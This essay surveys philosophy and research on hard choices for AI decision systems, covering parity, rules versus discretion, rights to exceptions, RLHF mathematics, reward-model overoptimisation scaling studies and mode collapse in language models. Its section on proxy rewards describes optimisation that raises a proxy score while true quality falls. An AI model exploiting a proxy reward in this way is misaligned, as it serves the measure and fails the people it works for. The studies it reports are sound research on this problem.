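Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that parity would be especially difficult for robots because it isn't transitive. For example, pie with cream can be on a par with sorbet, and sorbet on a par with plain pie, even though pie with cream is better than plain pie. A program therefore can't group options that are on a par and treat them alike. With 100 options, it may have to compare up to 4,950 pairs. Incomparability creates the same difficulty, so the problem applies to incomplete rankings in general.

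### A compromise that no weights select

Designers often combine several scores for each option into one, which is called scalarisation. They usually use a weighted sum. Suppose three jobs have scores out of ten for pay and health. Job A gets 8 and 2, job B gets 2 and 8, and job C gets 4 and 4. No job scores lower than another on both. If w is the weight on pay and 1 − w the weight on health, the totals are 2 + 6w for A, 8 − 6w for B and 4 for C.

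| Method | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.2 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 4 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.8 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Lower of the two scores | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Job A's total is 2 + 6w and job B's is 8 − 6w. These add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more. Job C, the compromise, always totals 4, so no choice of weights will select it. On a graph of pay against health, C is below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum never selects a point below that line. If C scored 5.5 on both pay and health, it would be above the line and would win for any w between about 0.42 and 0.58.

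Software that maximises the lower of the two scores chooses job C, so it was the weighted sum that excluded this compromise. But the software would also choose job C over a job that scored 3.9 for pay and 10 for health, and its choice depends on the units. If health were scored out of 100, the jobs would get 8 and 20, 2 and 80, and 4 and 40, and the software would choose job A. With a weighted sum, the designer can cancel a change of units by changing the weights.

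Whether the lost compromise matters also depends on how many people the office is placing. If it sends half of a large group to job A and half to job B, the averages are 5 for pay and 5 for health, which is better on both than sending everyone to job C. But each person still has either poor pay or poor health, so the averages are a good guide only if one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

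A designer can also keep the scores separate and find the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option matches on every score and beats on at least one. All three jobs are on it. The philosopher Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes how Bertsimas and colleagues used this method to study how donated livers are allocated in the United States. They simulated hundreds of policies and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and the distance organs travelled. The front showed which policies were worse than another in every respect, and the researchers left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Each policy still ranked patients by a single number, for example medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. People therefore chose between values once, in public, rather than each time a liver became available.

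### Two problems for AI agents

In the version of the paper presented at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Wang argues that current AI agents can neither identify nor resolve hard choices. Wang calls options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they aren't equal, whereas Chang uses the word for options that merely lack a common unit.

An agent that maximises a weighted sum can't identify options that are impossible to rank, because it always finds a winner or an exact tie. A Pareto front can leave options unranked, but it doesn't show which choices are hard. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on the front, because the cake is better for pleasure, yet nobody would find that choice hard. Measuring how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities over the options doesn't help either, because ignorance and equality can also produce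 an even spread.

Wang derives three problems for AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act on human values:

- **Blockage.** Even if every ethicist agreed about which values mattered, they might also agree that no exact set of weights was correct. An agent that needs exact weights can't follow them.
- **Untrustworthiness.** Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about a student torn between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. If the student had found the decision easy, we would wonder about his character, and we may feel the same about an agent that never finds a choice hard.
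- **Unreliability.** Someone who books a holiday in Lisbon instead of Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have talked herself into preferring it. A system that learns from her bookings can't tell which.

Blockage is the most serious of these. Untrustworthiness is mainly about how people feel towards an agent, and they might come to trust one with a good record. Wang also admits that ordinary computer programs have never recognised hard choices and that few people have minded, although AI agents do more general work with less supervision.

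The argument is also weaker for language models, which can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that these models predict text rather than weigh objectives, and that no study has shown that they can distinguish this kind of hardness from equality or uncertainty. The first claim is disputed. Wang accepts that a model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find hard, but doubts that enough people could label the examples reliably.

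The proposed remedy for the identification problem is a group of scoring models, each with slightly different weights. It builds on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz's idea that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. The agent chooses an option if every model ranks that same option first, and treats the choice as hard if the models disagree.

Suppose the permissible weights on pay run from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, job B beats job A by 5.6 to 4.4, and at 0.6 the totals are reversed, so the choice is hard. Raising job A's pay score from 8 to 8.5 doesn't change which job wins at either weight, although every model ranks the improved job above the old one. The group of models therefore passes the small-improvement test, which no single score can. If job A scored 9 for pay and 4 for health, every model would rank it above job B, by 6 to 5.6 at a weight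 of 0.4 and by 7 to 4.4 at 0.6.

Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't tested it. It shows that the limit comes from using one scoring function, since the remedy consists entirely of optimisers. But it has the weaknesses of weighted sums. In the example, every model ranks job C last. If the weights ran from 0.2 to 0.8, job C would be maximal, because neither of the other jobs would beat it in every model, but it wouldn't come first in any of them. The designer has to decide whether the screen should show every maximal option or only those that some model ranks first. Two different jobs that were equally good would also usually look like a hard choice, because changing the weights would break the tie.

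The problem of resolving hard choices would remain. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means moving from no preference to a preference by deliberating, without new information. People do this by reconsidering their aims, and Sartre's student would remake himself by deciding. Some AI systems can adjust their own objectives, but only within a framework that people have set. An agent can flip a coin or use fixed weights, but neither counts as resolving the choice.

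It isn't clear that anyone should try to solve this. An agent that could change its own objectives might change them in ways people didn't want and couldn't follow. One possible reason to build such agents, according to Wang, is that an agent may be accountable only for choices it has resolved itself. But Wang adds that most philosophers doubt AI agents can be accountable at all.

### A limit on machines, or a question for people

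Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and concludes that there are choices AI cannot and should not make. Machine learning needs an objective that reduces success to one number, and options on a par don't fit on such a scale. He also criticises the plan, associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, of having machines learn what people value by watching them choose. If a person creates some of her reasons in the act of choosing, the machine could not have learned all of them beforehand.

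Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified. An employer who accepts exactly the qualified people treats qualified men and women alike, but accepts 60% of the men and 30% of the women. To equalise those rates, the employer would have to reject qualified men or accept unqualified women. Goodman says that some definitions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one before a machine can apply it. But the arithmetic shows only that the definitions conflict. One might still be better for a particular employer, and Goodman would need a separate argument to rule that out.

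In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will make choices for people, but wants them to recognise hard choices, then stop and wait for a person. *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (The Dartmouth, 2024) describes this as a fourth output alongside better, worse and equal. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she calls the change necessary for alignment and says that no machine can make a commitment on someone's behalf.

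The two positions are compatible, because a machine that detects a hard choice and hands it to a person hasn't resolved it and so stays within Goodman's limit. But the machine can't detect a hard choice with a single score, and neither philosopher explains how it should detect one. Wang criticises both for this and for not specifying which kinds of AI they mean. A self-driving car may face many hard choices in a minute, and passing them all to the driver would defeat its purpose and could cause a crash.

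Chang and Wang also disagree about coin tosses. Chang thinks that in a hard choice, the way the options compare never justifies tossing a coin, though a shortage of time might. Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing one to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona. For choices like that, the software could pick at random and tell the traveller it had done so.

Leaving every grave choice to a person also has drawbacks. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it is sometimes an advantage that nobody is responsible for what autonomous machines decide. A doctor with one bed and two dying patients might be glad not to choose. Goodman would call that an evasion, but people who have had to make such choices may disagree.

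### Choices that close off a life

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) summarises the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of "opting", her word for a kind of big decision. Someone who opts makes a choice that will transform her and that she can't reverse, knowing what life she is giving up. Ullmann-Margalit contrasted this with converting, in which something overtakes a person's agency and gives her a new outlook, and drifting, in which she moves into a new life by small steps without noticing that she is committing herself. The distinction concerns how a person comes to her new life, and someone who drifted into it may still end up happy.

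This adds something to parity, because how hard a choice is doesn't determine whether it is trivial or means giving up another life. At 52, the man may not get a second chance to retrain. The software can estimate his chance of finding work as a bookkeeper, but that estimate doesn't cover how he will feel about the job after a year of doing accounts, when he may care about different things.

Ji argues that AI advice can create an "illusion of opting". The AI offers plenty of options and asks for consent, but its ranking or confident recommendation has already made one future look like the sensible one. Ji's main example is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. A chatbot praised them, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan advance and sent him to meet an agent who never appeared. The main problem there is fabrication, which would be wrong even in a trivial decision. Ji's other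 example fits the argument better. A student chooses computer science because AI makes it look like a safe career, and AI then changes the market for junior programmers.

Ji argues that AI systems and the institutions that use them should make clear what prediction can't settle, fit their advice to people's actual circumstances, and help repair the damage when a recommended path fails. At the employment office, repairing the damage might mean recording why the software favoured forklift driving and letting the man apply for bookkeeping later without losing his entitlement. These precautions are sensible, but Ji offers no measure of how often people suffer from the illusion. Ji accepts that parents and teachers also make some futures look more sensible than others, but says AI is different because it turns many loose, revisable influences into one fast path, a claim researchers could test.

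### The price of an incomplete ranking

The classic argument for completeness is the money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave someone worse off. Chang gives a version with careers. A woman finds investment banking and interior design hard to compare, and chooses design. Someone then offers her the same banking job without its year-end bonus. She finds this choice hard too, and takes the job. She now has a career plainly worse than one she turned down. A complete ranking would prevent this, because if design was at least as good as banking with the bonus, it was better than banking without it.

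A common reply is that she didn't have to make the second trade. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A wants to make every trade that ruins them, whereas this woman's preferences only allow the loss. Defenders of completeness, such as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, object that her preferences shouldn't even allow it.

Another reply is resolute choice, in which the woman makes a plan at the start and keeps to it, for example never to accept anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Software could follow the same rule if it kept a list of rejected options. The objection is that past offers would limit present choices. Two people with the same values and the same two job offers could face different rules because one of them turned down a bonus last week. The rule also fails if the earlier refusal happened at another office that doesn't share its records. People who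 think hard choices are cases of vagueness have a similar solution. Once the woman has settled on a meaning of "better" that favours design, she must keep to it to be consistent, so design also beats banking without the bonus.

The money pump shows that people can lose money if they act on an incomplete ranking and forget what they have refused. It doesn't show whether banking or design is better. An office that invented a ranking to protect itself would be consistent, but it would give some applicants a reason for their course that nobody believed.

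Incomplete rankings can also leave too many options. If 100 plans had independent random scores on each objective, the Pareto front would contain on average about 5 plans with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. A caseworker can discuss two courses with the man, but if her screen showed 44, she might choose the first, and what he does for a year would again depend on alphabetical order. Limiting the permissible weights shortens the list, but somebody has to justify the limits.

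Wang's rule of unanimity is especially sensitive to those limits. If nineteen of twenty models rank bookkeeping first and one at the edge of the permissible range ranks forklift driving first, the choice counts as hard. A designer could ignore the most extreme model, but would then have to say how much disagreement to ignore. For the employment office, it may be enough to set the limits generously, because a false alarm leads only to a ten-minute conversation with the man about what he wants. There is no time for such a conversation when a car is on a motorway, so its designers have to settle the weights before it leaves the factory.

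## Rules, exceptions and judgement

Like the car's designers, lawmakers have to settle cases before they meet them. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book V, chapter 10), Aristotle says that laws are general, but that on some matters no general statement is right every time. The lawmaker goes by what usually happens, knowing that this will sometimes give the wrong answer. Aristotle attributes these errors to the variety of human affairs, not to the law or the lawmaker.

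Aristotle's remedy is equity, which corrects a law where its generality leads to error. The judge should say what the lawmaker would have said if he had been present and had known about the case. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of a stone. Equity doesn't allow judges to follow their own preferences. It helps the man with the bad back if whoever set the employment office's target would have made an exception for him, but less if they cared only about cutting the benefits bill.

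### A vehicle in the park

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a rule against taking vehicles into a park to explain why lawmakers can't avoid this problem. Cars and buses are clearly vehicles, but people can reasonably disagree about roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words open texture.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H.L.A. Hart gives two reasons why rules can't settle every case in advance. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are unsettled for cases they haven't considered. People who banned cars from a park had decided that quiet mattered more than drivers' convenience, but not whether it mattered more than a child's pleasure in a toy car. Because they had no intention on that point, a judge has to make the choice herself.

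An ambulance is plainly a vehicle, but keeping it out while someone has a heart attack by the pond would be absurd. Lon Fuller, an American critic of Hart, argued that even clear words need to be read in the light of their purpose. He gave the example of local patriots who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. A longer definition of "vehicle" could deal with the toy car, where the meaning is unclear, but the ambulance needs an exception, and the council would have to foresee that need.

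### Why accept some wrong results?

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that a wrong result is not always a reason to depart from a rule. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), he points out that rules rest on generalisations that are sometimes false. A restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy customers, but the ban also keeps out a well-behaved dog and does nothing about a shouting guest. If the waiter may ignore the ban whenever that would serve its purpose better, the ban makes no difference to what he decides. A rule therefore matters only if people follow it in some cases where the result is wrong.

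Schauer thinks this is often worthwhile. Customers can read the sign and know what to expect, and the waiter can't favour his friends. The case for rules is strongest when the people who would otherwise decide are biased, hurried or badly informed. Suppose a rule gives the wrong result in 50 of 1,000 cases. An official with discretion corrects 40 of these errors but wrongly departs from the rule in 60 other cases, so the number of errors rises to 70. If she departed wrongly in only 20 cases, it would fall to 30. Researchers have studied which of these is closer to real life.

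### Is a calculated result a decision?

For Schauer, an official can decide well by applying a rule without reconsidering it. Others doubt that this is deciding. Heinz von Foerster, a founder of cybernetics, said that we can decide only questions that are in principle undecidable. On his view, if a procedure already fixes the answer, there is nothing left to decide, so a program's output is not a decision.

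In *Force of Law*, the French philosopher Jacques Derrida (1990) comes close to this view but words it more carefully. A judge has to treat everyone alike under a general law and also do justice to a person who is unlike anyone else. No further rule can tell her how to combine the two, yet she has to give judgment. Derrida calls this "the ordeal of the undecidable". He says that without it, she would only be working out a calculation, not making "a free decision", and the result might be legal but would not be just.

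Derrida's claim, if it describes good decisions, needs evidence that judges who go through the ordeal judge better. He gives none, and a judge can agonise for weeks and still convict the wrong person. The claim can't be refuted if it is a definition, but the applicant learns very little from it. He still wants to know whether the forklift course will hurt his back, even if the software's plan is not a free decision.

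Derrida doesn't disqualify a judge who follows clear law, for example by rejecting an appeal that arrived two days after the deadline. He says a just judgment must conform to existing law, but the judge must also interpret the rule afresh and take responsibility for it. A judge who acts as a "calculating machine" fails this test, and so does one who ignores the law and improvises. But a responsible judge and a mechanical one could reject the late appeal in the same words, and Derrida accepts that nobody can be sure that a free decision has taken place. His test therefore can't show that a particular human decision is better than a computed one.

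His more useful point is that the decision to calculate is not itself a calculation. People at the employment office chose to buy the software and to aim for employment at six months. They made a decision by anyone's definition and can answer for it, as can the officials who set the thresholds in Amoore's examples.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Susienka argues that people have a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, even if an AI system would reach the same conclusion. If a court sends someone to prison for life, a judge should appreciate what the sentence means for that person and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, she says, the court fails to respect the prisoner's dignity, and the people who hand over such decisions lose some of their own capacity for moral judgement.

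This argument holds even if the machine is as accurate as a person. It is harder to apply when the machine is more accurate, because many patients would prefer the right treatment from a program to the wrong one from a doctor who felt how serious the choice was. It is also weaker when the human decision-makers are officials who sign forty forms in an hour, because they don't bear much moral weight either.

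### When nobody is sure what the law requires

Some defenders of automation, including the law professor Aziz Huq, argue that complaints about bias or dignity establish a right to a better decision, not to a human one. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the legal scholar Cox (2026) replies that people often don't know what "better" means. The title refers to Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge.

Cox's argument concerns normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do. A judge can still have it after learning every relevant fact. It also differs from disagreement, because a judge who sits alone can be unsure which legal theory is right. Designers usually respond by picking the most plausible theory and building it into the machine. Cox gives two cases in which this is irrational.

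Suppose a judge is 51% confident in a theory that allows her to rule for either side, and 49% confident in one that requires her to rule for the plaintiff. Ruling for the plaintiff is acceptable under both theories. A machine that follows only the first theory might rule for the defendant, and so run a 49% risk of error for no benefit.

In the second case, she is 90% confident in a theory that favours the defendant, but under which a ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake. She gives a 10% chance to the other theory, under which a ruling for the defendant would be a huge mistake. If we rate the seriousness of a minor mistake as 1 and a huge one as 50, the expected seriousness is 0.9 for a ruling for the plaintiff and 5 for a ruling for the defendant. A machine with only the more plausible theory would rule for the defendant.

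A person's circumstances can matter in the same way. The employment office might be fairly sure that its duty is to get people into work, but think it possible that the state shouldn't make it harder for people to care for their parents. The man's care for his mother matters only on the second view. If the designers left that view out, the software will treat him like an applicant with no one to look after.

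These examples are an argument against fixing a single theory in advance, not against maximising. A program that used both theories and minimised expected loss would rule for the plaintiff in both of Cox's cases. This calculation assumes that the theories measure mistakes on a common scale. Cox says they often don't, and that nobody has a general solution.

She also concedes that her objection may not apply to machines that researchers build to be unsure of their objectives, act cautiously and ask people questions. She thinks judges who respond rationally to normative uncertainty will often publish reasons that differ from the ones they acted on, so the demand for an honest explanation doesn't favour people over machines.

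Cox wants to ask how much to settle at once, which she calls the scope of choice, instead of whether people or machines decide better. Drivers need to settle a lot in advance. Many learn not to swerve for squirrels, because swerving is likely to put the car in a ditch. The rule fails for kangaroos, but where kangaroos are rare, a car that can't recognise them may still be safer overall than a human driver who swerves for squirrels. Courts exist partly to confront hard cases, and they have time to think, so it can make sense for them to settle less in advance.

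### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, start from the fact that every data-driven rule will fail some people. Usually nobody can list these people beforehand, because anyone who could would correct the rule. They therefore propose that when a decision could do serious harm, the institution should presume that the rule does not fit the person, and inflict the harm only if it has taken enough care to rule out an exception.

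How much care is enough depends on the harm, on individualisation (how much relevant information about the person the rule uses), and on the uncertainty that remains, including uncertainty that no available information could remove. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official who must decide whether to confine a newborn for life on a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even a rule that used every fact available at birth would leave far too much uncertainty to justify the confinement.

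The proposal has a precedent in American law. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because courts must consider the character of the offender and the circumstances of the offence.

A person who claims the right doesn't have to prove that the rule led to an error. A person denied bail, for example, can never show that they would have turned up for trial. A court that set prison sentences by coin flip would violate the right every time, even when the sentence happened to be correct. An institution can also take proper care and still make a mistake, so a bad outcome alone doesn't violate the right.

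Before using a rule, the institution would have to assess the possible harm, justify how much the rule takes into account, and show that uncertainty affects the decision or is reported to the person who makes it. Afterwards, an applicant could challenge the result through a procedure modelled on American employment discrimination law. The applicant would first show that the institution had failed in one of these duties. The institution could reply that a change would take too many resources or do disproportionate harm to others. The applicant could then win by proposing an alternative that avoided those problems.

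Some of this is ordinary optimisation, since the doctor who treats whenever the probability of infection exceeds 10% is already balancing uncertainty against harm. The right adds a burden of proof and a duty to examine the basis for the probability, such as whether it comes from eleven records or ten thousand. It works best when one option is clearly the harmful one. At the employment office, either course could waste a year of the man's life, so a presumption against harm doesn't favour forklift driving or bookkeeping, though it gives the caseworker a reason to ask about his back. The right also doesn't guarantee that whoever considers the exception will judge it well.

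### What happens to the organisation

A right of this kind depends on people inside the institution who still look for exceptions. Two researchers at Kozminski University in Warsaw disagreed in 2026 about whether AI makes that less likely. Jemielniak, in *The Optimization Trap*, argues that AI often makes organisations less rational even when it improves their predictions. He names four ways in which it does so:

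- Proxy optimisation replaces a complicated goal with a measurable target.
- Automation bias leads staff to defer to a recommendation even when they have evidence against it.
- Decontextualisation turns a person into an instance of a category. His example is an American welfare system that required a fixed address and so shut out homeless people who qualified for help.
- Suppression of reflexive judgement means that people stop asking whether the target is the right one, partly because the numbers look precise and keep improving.

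In her reply, *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska accepts that all four problems are real but thinks he compares AI with an idealised picture of human judgement. Organisations suppressed awkward questions long before they used AI. She cites Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster, which traced how work routines kept people from recognising that something was going wrong. She also argues that failures such as a badly chosen proxy show a need for better design and auditing, and don't support a general conclusion about AI. A formal system can even help people question their assumptions, because they can inspect and compare its past decisions.

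Przegalinska is right about the comparison, because a clerk who must reject every form without an address would have shut out the same homeless people. Software may still make a difference. Jemielniak claims that it makes these habits worse, and testing that would require comparing similar organisations with and without it. Neither author does so. Przegalinska calls it an empirical question and describes the evidence as mixed.

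She also says researchers have moved well beyond his picture of AI. This is partly fair, because he says little about work on explaining models or designing them to work with people. But the most recent research she cites is from 2022, and she doesn't discuss current language models either.

The exchange matters for the argument from lost alternatives because only the first of the four mechanisms is about the objective. The other three depend on what the office records, whether its staff have the time and authority to disagree, and whether managers ever review the target. An office that used a paper checklist could have the same three problems.

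### Can a learned model contain the exceptions?

Engineers can object that the comparison with written rules is out of date, because a learned model isn't written as a sentence. A model trained on thousands of decisions by park wardens could let in ambulances and wheelchairs and turn away motorcycles without anyone having listed them. A decision tree twenty yes-or-no questions deep can sort cases into more than a million groups.

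This reply is right when the records include the relevant feature and the pattern repeats. If the office had asked about back trouble, and several hundred earlier applicants had reported it, the software could learn that few of them lasted in forklift jobs. It might also find exceptions that no caseworker had noticed, such as a course that works well except for people who live far from a bus route.

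Cen and Raghavan describe four sources of exceptions. A model may be too simple to capture a pattern, which a more flexible model can fix. A type of person may be rare in the data, which more data can often fix. People may use the model in conditions that differ from those that produced the data, or the data may lack something relevant. A more flexible model doesn't fix either of these last two problems.

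More data of the same kind cannot make up for missing information. Suppose that 100 men look identical in the office's records, but 20 of them have bad backs. The forklift course gets 72% of the healthy men into work and 22% of the others, or 62% overall. Bookkeeping gets 60% of either group into work. The software estimates both overall rates correctly, so it sends all 100 men on the forklift course and gets 62 into work. If the records showed who had a bad back, it would send those 20 to bookkeeping and get about 70 into work. A million more records without that field would only make the 62% estimate more precise.

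Adding fields can create a new problem because, as Cen and Raghavan point out, the more precisely a model describes someone, the fewer similar people it may have to learn from. Twenty yes-or-no fields have over a million possible combinations, so an office with 20,000 past applicants will have no records for most of them. The model then has to rely on people who resemble the applicant in only some ways, and those may not be the ways that matter.

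In 2022, Cen and Raghavan wrote that most data-driven rules, if not all, have fixed inputs and can't take in new kinds of information as people can. That is less true now, because a caseworker can type a paragraph about the man's back and his mother into a language model. Somebody still has to learn these facts, though. The man may not mention his mother on a form that doesn't ask about her, but he might tell a caseworker or a chatbot about her in conversation.

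New kinds of case are harder. If the wardens' decisions all date from before electric scooters, the model will still classify a scooter, perhaps by its resemblance to a bicycle or a motorcycle. The result may be right, but it can't be checked against the old decisions. A human warden has no precedent either, but she can think about what the ban is for and ask the council. A language model can do some of this too. Cox says such models now seem able to discuss moral questions about as well as a philosophy undergraduate. The warden's remaining advantage may be that the council has authorised her to make exceptions and can ask her to account for them.

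A model with many learned exceptions also lacks part of what Schauer valued in rules. Visitors can't read a million branches of a decision tree the way they can read a sign at the park gate, and the answer for their scooter may change when the council retrains the model. The council keeps one benefit of rules, because a warden who must follow the model can't make exceptions for her friends.

Disputed purposes are the hardest problem for the technical reply, because complete records wouldn't solve it. A model trained on wardens' decisions will learn any habit they have of turning away teenagers. A model trained to reduce noise complaints will enforce the rule as if its purpose were quiet. To choose between the two, the council has to settle the question that Hart's lawmakers left open. The employment office has the same choice to make about "suitable" work. If it trains its software on past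 placements, "suitable" will mean whatever caseworkers with forty files each were willing to accept.

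## Experiments on language models

AI companies train chatbots on people's choices, much as the employment office might train its software on past placements. Chatbots are far easier to study than offices because a researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, measure how much the answers vary, and compare them with the answers the model gave before a particular stage of training.

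### How a reward changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks one, a step called decoding, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text, producing a base model. In post-training, they usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then reward it for answers that score well.

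For maths and code, a program can often check whether an answer is right. For most other requests, developers pay people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score should be about 0.41 higher than B's. The score is a proxy for what people want from an answer.

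Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some very strange answers may also get high scores, so developers often subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) is the new model's, training tries to maximise

average score − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model shifts towards answers it used to give rarely. The best solution makes each π(y) proportional to

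π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

An answer that was originally a thousand times less likely than another needs a score about 6.9β higher to become equally likely, so a large β keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

β also determines how much disagreement among raters survives. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, which matches the raters exactly. With β = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time. With no penalty at all it always gives A, and the 40% of raters who prefer B never see it.

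### When a higher score means a worse answer

Because the reward model is only a proxy, pushing its score up should eventually make the answers worse. Measuring this directly would mean repeatedly asking people to judge new answers, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the proxies, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

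As the optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data it learned from. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to the starting model's score at d = a/b, so going twice the ideal distance loses the entire gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula based on results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

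Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked after almost the same amount of change as those of smaller ones. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score that a model reached at a given distance from its start. It only made the model stop moving sooner, much as ending the training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty is a version of Neth's "chill optimization" in which the developer has to guess the stopping point in advance.

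The curves also help narrow down the kind of Goodhart failure involved. Normally distributed noise in the proxy would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it, so the fall must come from either noise with a different distribution or another mechanism.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to results from these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the effect and may have made it worse.

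A 2026 test on newer models asks how much data the proxy needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, first prove an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, K is the largest KL allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. The best of 2M random draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average, and this limit grows very slowly with M. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The formula also suggests that K should grow in line with log(pM), because a smaller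 K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to provide the gold scores, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new requests, each proxy picked the best of n answers, with n up to 8,192. The highest average gold score at any n grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation, depending on the setting, but plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The finding that extra data brings smaller and smaller gains is therefore more certain than the exact formula.

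Neither study involved human raters, so the experiments show how far a proxy departs from the model used to train it, but not how far that model departs from people. Aouad and colleagues didn't train a language model by reinforcement learning, and to find each peak they needed the gold score, which a real developer wouldn't have. Still, both sets of results fit claim 3, that the objective omits things of value, better than they fit a complaint about maximising in general, because the same search does more good with a better proxy and starts to do harm when it goes further than the proxy's data can support.

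### Many models, similar answers

Optimisation can also narrow the range of a model's answers without making any of them worse. In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for mode collapse in everyday requests. They collected about 26,000 queries from real chatbot conversations, choosing ones that have many reasonable answers, and tested more than 70 models on 100 of these queries. Each model answered each query 50 times. They then converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Embeddings of answers with similar meanings have a similarity close to 1.

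When one model answered the same query repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

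The similarity scores look extreme partly because they are compared with scores for random pairs of answers to different queries. Those pairs score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they don't share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline of paired answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, depending on how the ideas were identified, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Models do repeat themselves, but the rate is two to three times this baseline, a much smaller difference than the original comparison suggested.

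Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted the metaphors by what they compared time to. In 2,150 answers from models in the original study, the river appeared in 90% and weaving in 3%, and the rest were spread across many rare comparisons. In their own sample from 15 newer models, the river appeared in 81%. This high concentration may reflect human habit, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Checking this would require metaphors written by people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some on a small scale, but they didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

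When they then reworded the request, telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings spread out much more widely. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives little weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the new metaphors were good.

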